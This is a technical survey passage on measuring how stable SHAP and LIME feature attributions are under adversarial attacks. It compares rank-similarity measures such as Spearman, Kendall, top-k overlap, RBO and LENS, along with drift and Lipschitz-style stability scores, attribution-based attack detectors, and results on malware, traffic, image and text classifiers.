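If SHAP values jump between two close points on either side of the decision boundary, the model or the explained output jumps too. For LIME, the difference should be no larger than its noise floor unless a bin edge lies between the points. Searching the line from x to x′ for such a pair finds only one crossing, but the line may cross the boundary several times.

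When the clean input is unavailable, a researcher can compare the explanation of x′ with those of ordinary members of its new class to see whether it looks normal. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) used SHAP this way on image classifiers. It computed SHAP values for the 64 or 128 neurons in the last layer before the output, rather than for the pixels, for each of the ten classes. In one example, an attack made the model classify a car as a cat. The altered image's SHAP values combined parts of the patterns typical of cars and of cats, while those of ordinary cat images showed only the cat pattern.

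### Using explanations to diagnose an attack

If an explanation changes because the model now relies on something else, the change may help show how the attack worked. Amich and Eshete explained inputs after successful attacks and checked each feature the attacker had altered. They counted an alteration as helpful to the attack if the feature now pushed the prediction towards a wrong class, and as counterproductive if it pushed towards the original one.

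The experiments covered eight models, seven that detect malware (explained with LIME) and one that reads handwritten digits (explained with SHAP). On average, 55% of the attacked inputs had mostly helpful alterations, and 36% of alterations were counterproductive. For the two models that used static properties of Windows programs, about 96% of inputs had mostly helpful alterations, compared with 33% to 67% for the five that used recorded behaviour.

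A feature can push towards the original class even though altering it helped the attack. After the sign step on the loan applicant, income still has a SHAP value of +0.70 and tenure +0.20, because both remain above average. By Amich and Eshete's definition, half of the alterations were therefore counterproductive, although all four contributed to the refusal. Subtracting the clean attributions from the perturbed ones correctly shows a shift towards refusal for every feature: −0.20 for income, −0.16 for debt, −0.10 for tenure and −0.12 for utilisation.

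This matters less for the five models that used recorded behaviour. Their features are binary and the attacker only changed zeros to ones, so LIME's coefficient compares the same two values as the attack. It's a bigger problem for the digit model, and possibly for the static features, many of which are continuous.

Amich and Eshete also ran a more convincing test, using explanations of the clean inputs to choose which features to attack. The accuracy of the attacked models fell by a further 13 percentage points on average, and reached zero for four of the five behaviour-based models. Measuring accuracy doesn't require an explainer, so this is independent evidence that the attributions contained real information about the models. It also means that attackers, as well as defenders, can use explanations.

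### Detecting attacks from attributions

Several researchers have used the shift in attributions to detect adversarial inputs. Fidel and colleagues trained a neural network that takes SHAP values as input and classifies an image as normal or adversarial. Its AUC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they left one type of attack out of training and tested the detector on that type, the overall AUC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST. These are good results for attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

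*ML-LOO* (2019) describes a simpler signal. The method masks one feature at a time and uses the drop in the predicted class's probability as that feature's attribution. These attributions vary more in size for adversarial images than for clean ones. Like the SHAP detector, this method needs only the suspicious input.

Maseno and colleagues compared SHAP values before and after an attack on an LSTM and a GRU, two sequence-processing neural networks that classified internet traffic. Their basic detector raised an alarm if the average attribution changed too much or if too few of the top features stayed the same. A second version used logistic regression to combine six such measurements.

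| Test | LSTM AUC | GRU AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, fixed thresholds | 0.815 | 0.752 |
| 100 inputs, logistic regression | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| 2,000 inputs, fixed thresholds | 0.705 | 0.732 |

The larger test used a faster, gradient-based SHAP method instead of KernelSHAP, so sample size may not be the only reason its scores were lower. Maseno and colleagues treat the larger test as more credible and describe the shift in attributions as an extra signal rather than a complete defence.

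The detector may be less useful than its results suggest, because it needs the clean version of each suspicious input. A defender who had the clean version could compare the two inputs, or the two predictions, directly. In the 100-input test, a case counted as adversarial only if the attack changed the prediction, so the "normal" cases were failed attacks. The published accuracy, recall and specificity for the larger test imply that 37% of the LSTM cases and 47% of the GRU cases counted as adversarial. Those shares match the rates at which the attack changed predictions, so the larger test probably used the same definition.

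Under that definition, the AUC measures how well a change in attributions indicates a change in the label, which anyone can see by comparing the two predictions. It doesn't measure how well the detector separates attacked traffic from untouched traffic. The GRU detector raised an alarm in 14% of the "normal" cases, but its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is unknown.

### An attacker who expects the detector

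Attackers who know about a detector can try to fool both it and the model. Fidel and colleagues left such attacks to future work, noting that they would be difficult because the SHAP calculation isn't differentiable. This prevents attackers from using gradient-based search, the easiest method. But XAIFooler searches for damaging changes to LIME explanations without gradients, so the lack of a gradient makes these attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

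The failure of an earlier detector, AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), shows why defences need to be tested. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), AmI finds the neurons in a face-recognition network that respond to features such as eyes and noses, strengthens them, weakens the others, and raises an alarm if the prediction changes. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced its detection rate to 0% for attacks that accept any wrong identity, even when the attacks took no account of the defence.

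*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) disputes how general this result is, because AmI still detected Carlini's attack under different settings. But in the same experiments, AmI was very sensitive to its settings, which a defender has to choose before seeing the attack. AmI's failure shows that a high detection rate means little until someone has seriously tried to defeat the detector, but it doesn't prove that the SHAP detectors would fail too, because AmI doesn't use SHAP or LIME.

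The most direct way for an attacker to avoid an alarm is to flip the label while keeping the explanation the same, which researchers call an explanation-preserving attack. A high correlation between the rankings for x and x′ then shows that the attack has succeeded, not that the explainer is reliable. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, point out that most theory on robust attributions covers only attacks that keep the prediction unchanged, and that SHAP and LIME have no guarantee against explanation-preserving attacks. For SHAP, the minimum change that Boopathy and colleagues proved limits what the attacker can hide, but this minimum is small for an input close to the decision boundary, and the ranking may not change at all.

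Wang and Jia study a model that classifies many random subsets of the features and takes a majority vote. They score each feature by how often the subsets containing it vote for the predicted class. If an attacker alters a few features, only subsets containing at least one of them can change their votes, so the altered features tend to rise in the ranking when the overall prediction flips. They prove that some of the altered features must then appear among the top-ranked ones, as long as the attacker altered few enough. The proof doesn't cover ordinary SHAP or LIME, or attacks like the sign step, which changes every feature a little.

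## What Spearman, Kendall, top-k overlap and rank-biased overlap count and miss

The choice of similarity measure can decide the result when comparing explanations. In their 2024 study of similarity measures, Burger and colleagues compared LIME's explanations of a patient's description of heartburn before and after a word-replacement attack. Their similarity was 0.10 by one measure, 0.50 by another and 0.90 by a third.

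In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists when they consider two explanations to disagree. 84% relied on the set of top features, usually the first five to ten. The direction of each feature's effect mattered to 76%, the order of the top features to 72%, and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score, to 64%. The interviews concerned disagreement between different explainers, but people presumably read an explanation the same way after an attack.

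### What each measure counts as a change

Because Spearman correlation squares the rank differences, one feature that moves ten places costs as much as 100 features that move one place each. Kendall's tau counts pairs of features instead. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature first and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n features,

τ = (C − D) / [n × (n − 1) / 2]

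The sign step on the loan applicant reversed two of the six pairs, income with debt and tenure with utilisation, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, while Spearman's ρ is 0.6. Both measures run from −1 to 1, but the same value means different things on each. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret, because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that kept their order, here two thirds. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also uses pairwise rank agreement, which is this share computed over a chosen set of features.

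Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common. It ignores the order within the top k and all lower-ranked features. Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either top k. If two explanations share three of their top five features, top-5 overlap is 3/5 = 0.6 and Jaccard overlap is 3/7 = 0.43. For a fixed k, each can be computed from the other, so reporting both adds no information.

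Two random rankings of n features have an expected top-k overlap of k/n. That is 0.125 for the top five of 40 features, but 0.75 for the top three of the loan model's four. The loan model's top-3 overlap can't fall below 2/3, because any two sets of three features drawn from four share at least two.

Rank agreement, a stricter variant of top-k overlap, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If a new feature enters at the top and pushes the previous top four down one place, top-5 overlap is 0.8 and rank agreement is 0.

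Rank-biased overlap (RBO) comes from research on search engines. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists that may be incomplete or share only some items, and whose top places matter most. It combines the top-k overlaps at every depth. If Aₖ is the overlap at depth k,

RBO = (1 − p) × [A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …]

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. A small p puts most of the weight on the top of the list, and a large p spreads it out (Corsi and Urbano, 2024, *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*). One way to choose p is to imagine a reader who starts with the top feature and moves on to the next with probability p each time. RBO is the expected overlap at the depth where this reader stops. That depth averages 2 for p = 0.5 and 10 for p = 0.9.

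Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is an infinite sum over list depths. When both explanations rank all n features, the overlap is 1 from depth n onwards, and those depths contribute the remaining weight. Software that stops the sum at depth ten gives two identical lists an RBO of 0.65 at p = 0.9. Two random rankings of 40 features have an expected RBO of about 0.05 at p = 0.5 and about 0.25 at p = 0.9.

### Three changes to a ranking of 40 features

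Suppose an explanation ranks 40 features, and an attack reverses the order of the top five, shuffles the other 35 at random, or swaps the top five as a block with the next five. The shuffled row gives expected values.

| Change | Spearman | Kendall | Top-5 overlap | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five reversed | 0.996 | 0.974 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Other 35 shuffled | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
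| Top five swapped with next five | 0.977 | 0.936 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Reversing the top five of 40 features gives squared rank differences of 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, which sum to 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/63,960 = 0.996. Only ten of the 780 pairs change order, so τ = 1 − 20/780 = 0.974. Both correlations are close to perfect even though the top five are in reverse order. RBO with p = 0.5 is much lower because it puts 94% of its weight on the first four depths, where the overlaps are 0, 0, 1/3 and 3/4.

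Shuffling the bottom 35 features has the opposite effect. They form 595 of the 780 pairs, and a random shuffle reverses half of those pairs on average, so both correlations fall sharply although the top five don't change. RBO stays high because, with p = 0.5, the first five depths alone contribute 0.97.

Top-5 overlap is 1 for both the reversal and the shuffle, so it detects neither. It falls to 0 for the third change, which moves all of the original top five features out of the top five, although Spearman is still 0.977.

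RBO is useful here only with the right p. With p = 0.9, it gives nearly the same score whether the perturbation reverses the features people read or shuffles the ones they ignore. With p = 0.5, the score depends mostly on whether the top feature changed. It is at most 0.5 if the top feature changed and at least 0.69 if it didn't, because the two rankings then share at least one feature at every depth.

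### Unimportant features and near-ties

The shuffled case is common in data with many features, because most attributions are close to zero and tiny changes reorder them. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) retrained neural networks on biological data with 351 features. Rank correlation fell as the researchers added noise features, but they suspect the real features mostly stayed in the same general range of ranks. The remedy is a measure that gives more weight to the top, or a correlation computed only over features that reach the top ten in either explanation. This restriction lowers Spearman for the reversed top five from 0.996 to 0.76.

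Top-weighted measures are more sensitive to swaps between nearly tied features at the top of the ranking. If the first two features have almost equal attributions, a negligible change can swap them, which halves RBO at p = 0.5. A researcher can avoid this by treating two features as tied when their attributions differ by less than some tolerance. The tolerance can come from the noise floor if the explainer is random, but for an exact explainer it has to be the smallest difference that would matter to a user.

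With a tolerance of 0.15 in the loan example, income and debt (0.90 and 0.80 in absolute size) are tied for the clean applicant, and tenure and utilisation (0.20 and 0.24) are tied for the perturbed one. Using average ranks for ties, Spearman rises from 0.6 to 0.89. Each swapped pair is tied either before or after the attack, so 0.6 overstates the evidence of a reordering. The tolerance has to be fixed before the attack, because a large enough one would tie every feature and leave no ranking.

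The score also depends on how the software handles ties. According to Corsi and Urbano, breaking them at random adds noise, while breaking them by a fixed order inflates similarity, as it did for KernelSHAP's tied zeros. Kendall's tau has two standard corrections for ties. τ_a averages over all ways of breaking them and suits comparing a ranking with a reference. τ_b adjusts for the information lost to ties and suits comparing two rankings of equal standing. In the loan example with the 0.15 tolerance, τ_a is 0.67 and τ_b is 0.8, compared with 0.33 without ties. Corsi and Urbano provide the same two corrections for RBO.

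### Arbitrary cuts and missing signs

Top-k overlap depends on the choice of k. If the fifth and sixth of 40 features swap places, top-5 overlap falls to 0.8, while top-4 and top-6 overlap stay at 1. *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) describes a simple alternative, average overlap, which is the mean of the overlaps at every depth. Over the first ten depths, it is 0.98 for this swap and 0.71 when the top five are reversed. Reporting the overlap at several values of k also works, provided the researcher chose them before seeing the results.

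A ranking by absolute attribution also misses changes of direction, and stays the same even if every attribution changes sign.

The choice between signed and absolute attributions has affected published results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) scrambled the weights of image classifiers to test whether their explanations changed, as they should, and reported rank correlations with and without absolute values. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), later work found that integrated gradients passes this test with signed attributions but fails it with absolute ones.

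A stability test can capture both the magnitude and the sign of attributions by ranking features by absolute value and also reporting sign agreement. Sign agreement is the share of the top k features that appear in both explanations with the same sign. Like any signed measure, it requires both explanations to be for the same class.

### Correlated features that trade places

Two features that carry nearly the same information can swap ranks with little effect on what a reader learns from the explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study such swaps when a model is retrained, in *The Attribution Impossibility*. Suppose training can produce one good model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. The ranking must then change between the two models, be wrong about one of them, or declare a tie. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public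 datasets.

Their remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report features as tied when the average doesn't separate them. This doesn't directly apply to an attack on the input, because the model is fixed and an average over 25 models doesn't explain the one the bank uses.

Adding up the attributions of correlated features and ranking the groups works with a single model. An example in *$\phi$-Table* (2025) helps show why. It fits a linear model to the output x₁ + x₂, where the two features have a correlation below 1. Both coefficients are 1, and if the correlation is 0.95, each feature has a covariance of 1.95 with the output. If a small disturbance changes the covariances to 2.00 and 1.90, the coefficients become 2 and 0. All the credit then goes to one feature, but the sum is still 2.

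Grouping features can also hide changes. Attributions of opposite sign cancel when summed, and a large enough group would make almost any explanation look stable. The groups should therefore be defined from the data before the attack.

### Averages over many inputs

An average correlation of 0.90 over 100 inputs could mean that every input scored 0.90, or that 95 rankings stayed the same and five reversed completely, since (95 − 5)/100 = 0.90. The second result is much worse for the five people whose explanations reversed. Reporting the lowest score, a low percentile such as the fifth, or the share of inputs below the noise floor would distinguish the two cases.

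### Shifts to neighbouring pixels

In images, top-k overlap gives no credit for nearby pixels, so a shift of one pixel can count as complete disagreement. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this makes explanations look more fragile than they are, and that even random noise can look like a strong attack.

Their correction, LENS, accepts pixels within a small window:

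1. Find the top k pixels before and after the attack.
2. Draw a square around each pixel in one of the sets, extending w pixels in every direction. For w = 1 the square is 3 × 3, and for w = 3 it is 7 × 7.
3. Count the share of the other set that lies inside any of these squares.

The score is called LENS-precision when the squares are drawn around the new pixels and LENS-recall when they are drawn around the original ones. For rank correlations, each pixel's attribution is instead averaged with its neighbours' before ranking.

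On the small-image datasets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, an attack by Ghorbani and colleagues reduced the top-100 overlap for integrated gradients to about 40%, while LENS-precision with w = 1 stayed above 90%. For one photograph of a flower, the top-1,000 overlap was 0.14, and LENS-precision was 0.37 with w = 1 and 0.62 with w = 2. On ImageNet with random noise, using w = 3 raised the scores for a normally trained network from 0.38 to 0.79 for plain gradients and from 0.26 to 0.71 for integrated gradients. The experiments don't cover KernelSHAP or LIME, which gives every pixel in a segment the same score.

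Some of this increase comes from a higher chance level. If 1,000 pixels were scattered at random over a 224 × 224 image, 7 × 7 squares around them would cover about 62% of it. Two unrelated sets of this kind would then score about 0.62 on LENS with w = 3, compared with 0.02 on top-1,000 overlap. Important pixels usually cluster, so the true chance level is probably lower, but a LENS score of 0.71 is still much weaker evidence of stability than it appears.

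Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare explanation maps from before and after perturbation, and report that 70% of responses agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k overlap. But a response counted for LENS if the person found the two maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the perturbed one. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-k overlap. Picking among these four answers at random would have given 75% for LENS and 25% for top-k overlap.

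LENS also hasn't been tested against a strong attack designed to lower it. When the researchers used LENS as the attack's objective, the attack became weaker by both measures, which they take as a sign that such attacks need new ideas. High LENS scores therefore show only that attacks built for other measures mostly move importance to nearby pixels.

### Synonyms and success rates in text

Text has a similar problem. If an attack replaces "sick" with "sickly", an ordinary measure treats them as unrelated features. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives an example in which "I've been feeling really sick" becomes "I've been feeling real sickly", and "worried" becomes "alarmed". LIME's seven top words before and after were:

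- Before: rash, body, worried, really, sick, feeling, over
- After: body, rash, alarmed, feeling, sickly, over, real

The lists contain ten distinct words and share four of them, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.40. Burger's correction matches each original word with its replacement and gives the pair partial credit based on how similar the words are. This raises the score to 0.64, which implies an average credit of about 0.8 for the three pairs.

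The published RBO of 0.88 for this example, with p = 0.5 and synonym weighting, can't be right. The two rankings start with "rash" and "body", and neither word replaces the other, so the score can't exceed 0.5. A credit of 0.8 per synonym pair would raise RBO from 0.39 to about 0.46.

Both this study and the earlier one by Burger and colleagues attacked LIME explanations of DistilBERT, with 50 attempts for each combination of dataset, measure and threshold. An attack succeeded if it lowered the similarity below the threshold. The table gives success rates for descriptions of medical symptoms.

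| Measure | 30% threshold | 50% threshold | 50% threshold, synonym-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 6% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 18% | 92% | 0% |
| "Kendall" | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 6% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 2% | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0% | 8% | 0% |

A paper could therefore report that LIME is almost always or almost never vulnerable to the same type of attack. The threshold also has to stay outside LIME's ordinary variation between runs. Burger and colleagues note that thresholds near 70% start to approach that variation on some datasets.

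At p = 0.5, RBO had a success rate of 24% on this dataset and 40% on a second, whether the threshold was 50% or 60%. The rates were the same at both thresholds because no explanation can score between 0.5 and 0.69.

The formula both studies use for the "Kendall" row counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, not the pairs that changed order. The row therefore doesn't support their conclusion that Kendall's τ is too sensitive. If the last of 40 features moves to the top, every position has a different feature, so the formula gives a similarity of 0, while Kendall's τ is 0.90. In the "sick" example, the formula also gives 0, but τ is 0.52 if each replacement counts as the same feature as the original. The footrule also differs from Spearman correlation, because it adds up rank differences without squaring them.

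Synonym weighting appears to reduce the footrule's success rate from 92% to 0%, but the weighted formula is too lenient. It divides the difference in position by the similarity of the two words. If a replacement keeps the original word's position, the difference is zero, so the pair counts as a perfect match however unrelated the words are. An attack could therefore replace the top word with one of a different meaning without increasing the measured distance.

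The Jaccard results are more believable but depend on what counts as a synonym. Averaged over the four thresholds, weighting cut the success rate on the symptom descriptions from 64% to 8% with GloVe, which scores words by the contexts they share, and to 28% with the WordNet thesaurus. On the second dataset, of gender-bias sentences, the rate fell from 54% to 1% with GloVe and 34% with WordNet. These figures are hard to reconcile with Burger's conclusion that the source of the synonyms isn't particularly important. Words with opposite meanings often share contexts, so weighting with GloVe can also count a replacement as similar when a reader would consider it a real change.

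Burger applied the weighting only after the attacks had finished, so the attacks were optimized against the ordinary measures. An attack optimized against the weighted measure would probably succeed more often. A lenient score is therefore most useful alongside the strict one. If top-k overlap is low but the lenient score is well above its chance level, the explanation has probably shifted to neighbouring pixels or synonyms. If both are low, the explanation has changed in a more important way.

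### An explanation that never changes

An explainer that ranked every applicant's features alphabetically would score 1 on Spearman, Kendall, top-k overlap and RBO, because the order would always be debt, income, tenure, utilisation, however the attack changed the applicant's data. Its noise floor would be perfect too. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) make the same point about the largest change in an explanation within a given distance of the input. A constant explanation minimises that change, and they call such an explanation vacuous.

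They pair it with a measure of faithfulness called infidelity. For a random change I to the input, an explanation φ made of slopes predicts that the score will change by I·φ, the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

infidelity = average of [I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

In the loan model, LIME without bins recovers the slopes and has an infidelity of 0. Suppose the alphabetical explainer gives every applicant attributions of 0.4 for debt, 0.3 for income, 0.2 for tenure and 0.1 for utilisation. If the changes to the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, its infidelity is the sum of its squared errors in the slopes:

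(0.4 + 0.8)² + (0.3 − 1.0)² + (0.2 − 0.5)² + (0.1 + 0.6)² = 2.51

An explanation that gave every feature an attribution of zero would do better, with 2.25.

SHAP values are contributions rather than slopes, so they need a different version of the check. A researcher can set some features to their background values and compare the change in the score with the sum of those features' attributions. For the clean applicant, setting debt to the average raises the score by 0.80, which matches debt's attribution of −0.80.

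The choice of changes to the input also affects which explainer looks most faithful. Sarpong and Commey note that small random changes to all features test robustness to noise, while changes to a few features test the effect of removing them. Yeh and colleagues show that Shapley values minimise infidelity for one way of choosing which features to remove, so comparing SHAP with LIME that way would favour SHAP.

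Faithfulness can't replace stability either. *$\phi$-Table* proves that a linear explanation can fit the model's output perfectly and still have coefficients that change drastically after a tiny disturbance, as in the example of two correlated features. A linear explanation can also have very stable coefficients but explain almost none of the output.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a trade-off between faithfulness and stability when the model is very sensitive to its input, as in example B. Checking faithfulness therefore helps identify the cause of a low correlation after an attack. If the explanation is faithful at both the clean and the perturbed input, the model is the more likely cause. If it is unfaithful at either, the explainer may be the cause.

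The table below matches each measure to how people use the explanation. Each measure also needs a noise floor and a check that the explanation is faithful at both the original and perturbed inputs. None of the measures detects changes in attributions that leave the ranking the same, as happened in Patel's experiment with binned ages.

| What people use | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
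| The set of top features | Top-k overlap at several k, or average overlap | The chance level, k/n |
| The top features in order | RBO, with p chosen so that 1/(1 − p) is the usual reading depth | p, and how often the top feature changed |
| The whole ranking | Kendall's τ_b, or Spearman with average ranks for ties | The number of features and the tolerance for ties |
| The order of two particular features | Pairwise rank agreement | The gap between their attributions |
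| The direction of each effect | Sign agreement in the top k | The explained class |
| Groups of correlated features | Any of the above, on summed attributions | How the researcher chose the groups |
| Regions of an image | LENS next to top-k overlap | The window size and both chance levels |
| Words that an attack may replace | Synonym-weighted RBO next to ordinary RBO | The source of the synonyms |
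| Explanations for many people | The lowest score and the fifth percentile | The number of inputs |

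## Scores based on the size of the change

Rank measures miss any change that keeps the features in the same order, such as an attack that halves every attribution. Drift, the average absolute change in attribution between the clean and perturbed inputs, captures these changes. The sign step at ε = 0.2 changed the loan applicant's four SHAP values by a total of 0.58, so the drift is 0.145.

But drift does not measure whether the ranking changes. Moving a feature by 0.2 in either direction changes its attribution by 0.2 times the size of its weight, so all sixteen ways of moving the four features by 0.2 give a drift of 0.145, including the seven that change the ranking.

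Drift also divides the total change, here 0.58, by the number of features. If the bank added four features that the model ignores, drift would halve to 0.0725, even though the attack, the other attributions and the total change would stay the same.

### Dividing by the distance the input moved

A large change in the explanation is less worrying if the input also changed a lot. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, therefore divide one by the other. Their local Lipschitz ratio is

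L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for x′ within ε of x

The double bars mean a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the loan applicant's sign step, the explanation moves by 0.30 and the input by 0.40, so the score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The ratio usually has units, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it unitless. If the bank records income in thousands of pounds and one standard deviation is 15, the same step moves income by 3 instead of 0.2. The ratio then falls from 0.75 to 0.10, even though the SHAP values are the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also suggest comparing ratios across explainers, which mixes LIME's slopes with SHAP's contributions.

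The ratio is most misleading when its denominator is tiny. In example B, where the model switches from b to c as a falls to zero, the SHAP values move by a distance of 0.65 at the switch. The shortest step across the switch gives a ratio of about 6.5 from a = 0.1 and about 650 from a = 0.001. The explanation changes by the same amount in both cases, so the ratio mostly measures how close the input was to the switch.

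Tree models have many such jumps, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME and SHAP on random forests. They used 200 test inputs per dataset and limited the search for the worst neighbour to 40 evaluations. Random explainers inflate the ratio further, because their noise doesn't shrink as x′ approaches x. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.05, noise alone adds 0.5 to the ratio at a distance of 0.1 and 50 at a distance of 0.001. The paper concludes that explainers that only query the model are less stable than gradient-based ones, but it reports no noise floor, so some of that difference may be sampling noise.

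For categorical data, they compare x only with real rows within ε of it, as they did for about 600 defendants in the COMPAS data. Every neighbour is then a possible person, and two different rows of categories can't be arbitrarily close. However, the search misses any damaging input that isn't in the test set.

### A fixed radius and no denominator

Maximum sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r of the input:

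maximum sensitivity = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ for ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

In example B, crossing the switch counts as a change of 0.65 whether x starts at 0.1 or 0.001, provided the radius r is large enough to reach the switch. Maximum sensitivity is at most the Lipschitz ratio times r. For the gradients of a ReLU network, it stays finite even when the ratio has no upper limit.

These scores have no denominator to distort them, but they also aren't corrected for scale, so doubling every attribution doubles the score. Yeh and colleagues report 0.35 for KernelSHAP on handwritten digits, against 0.47 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for gradients multiplied by the input. On CIFAR-10 the order was the same, but the values were proportionally closer (0.93, 1.08 and 1.15). They estimated these maxima by random sampling, so a targeted attack could probably find larger ones.

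### Dividing by the clean attribution and the output

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the Lipschitz ratio assumes the model behaves alike at nearby inputs. In a small neural network they trained, some neighbours of an input kept its class but had internal representations closer to those of the other class. An explanation should change there. Their relative scores use percentage changes in the attributions, and the first divides by the percentage change in the input:

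relative input stability = the largest value of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation. The divisions by e(x) and x are feature by feature. The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero when the input barely changes.

Percentages make different explainers easier to compare, but they give the least important features the most influence. After the loan applicant's sign step, utilisation's attribution has changed by 100% and income's by 22%. Utilisation ranks last on the clean input but supplies 83% of the squared length in the numerator. The score is also undefined if any attribution or feature value is zero, and binary features are often zero. ε_min doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to the length of the whole denominator.

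Relative output stability uses the same numerator but divides by the change in the model's score, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, again with ε_min as a minimum. This is a problem when the output barely changes, because the denominator is then ε_min, a value the researcher chose. For example, if the loan applicant's income falls by 0.08 and their debt by 0.10, the two effects cancel and the score stays at 0.38. The table compares this step with the sign step at ε = 0.1, which keeps the loan approved but swaps income and debt.

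| Measure | Sign step, ε = 0.1 | Step that leaves the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.8 | 1 |
| Drift | 0.073 | 0.040 |
| Lipschitz ratio | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Relative input ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Relative output ratio, ε_min = 0.001 | 1.9 | 134 |
| Relative output ratio, ε_min = 0.01 | 1.9 | 13 |

The step that does not change the ranking has a much worse output ratio than the other. The score is the largest ratio among the neighbours, so a search will tend to find steps like this one. The relative input ratio is 1 for every perturbation of this applicant, because each SHAP value is a weight times a feature value and changes by the same percentage as the feature.

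Agarwal and colleagues divide by the output change so that an explanation isn't penalised for changing because the model's behaviour did. That aim is reasonable, but an unchanged output doesn't show that the model is treating two inputs alike, as the cancelling changes in income and debt show. Their third score, relative representation stability, instead divides by the percentage change in a neural network's hidden layer. This is closer to what they want to measure, but it can't be applied to a tree ensemble, which has no hidden layer.

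They tested seven explainers, including LIME, SHAP and a random control, on three datasets about credit, bail and income. For each of 100 test inputs they drew 50 perturbations. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable by the representation and output scores, with an average advantage of 12.7%. The perturbations were random, so this says little about targeted attacks. All three scores also require the predicted class to stay the same, so a label-flipping attack gets no score at all. (The paper attributes this condition to the original Lipschitz ratio too, but the published definition doesn't contain it.)

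### Choosing an attack for a tree ensemble

A drift score also depends on the attack that produced the perturbed inputs. Two studies of security classifiers show that it is easy to mistake a weak attack for a strong one.

In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) attacked small neural networks that detect phishing websites and network intrusions. They measured SHAP drift on 256 inputs per dataset and concluded that the features with the steepest gradients also drift the most. The evidence in the text is thin, because none of the three phishing features they name as most influential is among the two they name as drifting most.

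Surprisingly, the study also found that a repeated sign method did less damage than a single sign step. The repeated method took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, while the limit went up to 0.30. In their second study, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the result to the clipping that keeps each step within the limit, but the short total distance is a simpler explanation and fits their results. On the intrusion data, the repeated method did more damage than the single step once it used steps of 0.05, which were long enough to reach the limit. Drift measured with the shorter steps would be too low for the same reason.

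The second study covers random forests and XGBoost on four datasets: phishing websites (48 features), UNSW-NB15 network traffic (43), NF-ToN-IoT traffic from connected devices (10) and HIKARI-2021 encrypted traffic (83). The features are measured in standard deviations, and ε takes ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.30. The robustness index is the classifier's average accuracy over that range.

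Three attacks only query the model. ZOO estimates a gradient by finite differences and then takes a sign step. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label and moves along the decision boundary.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Index, ZOO | Index, Square Attack | Index, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
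| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

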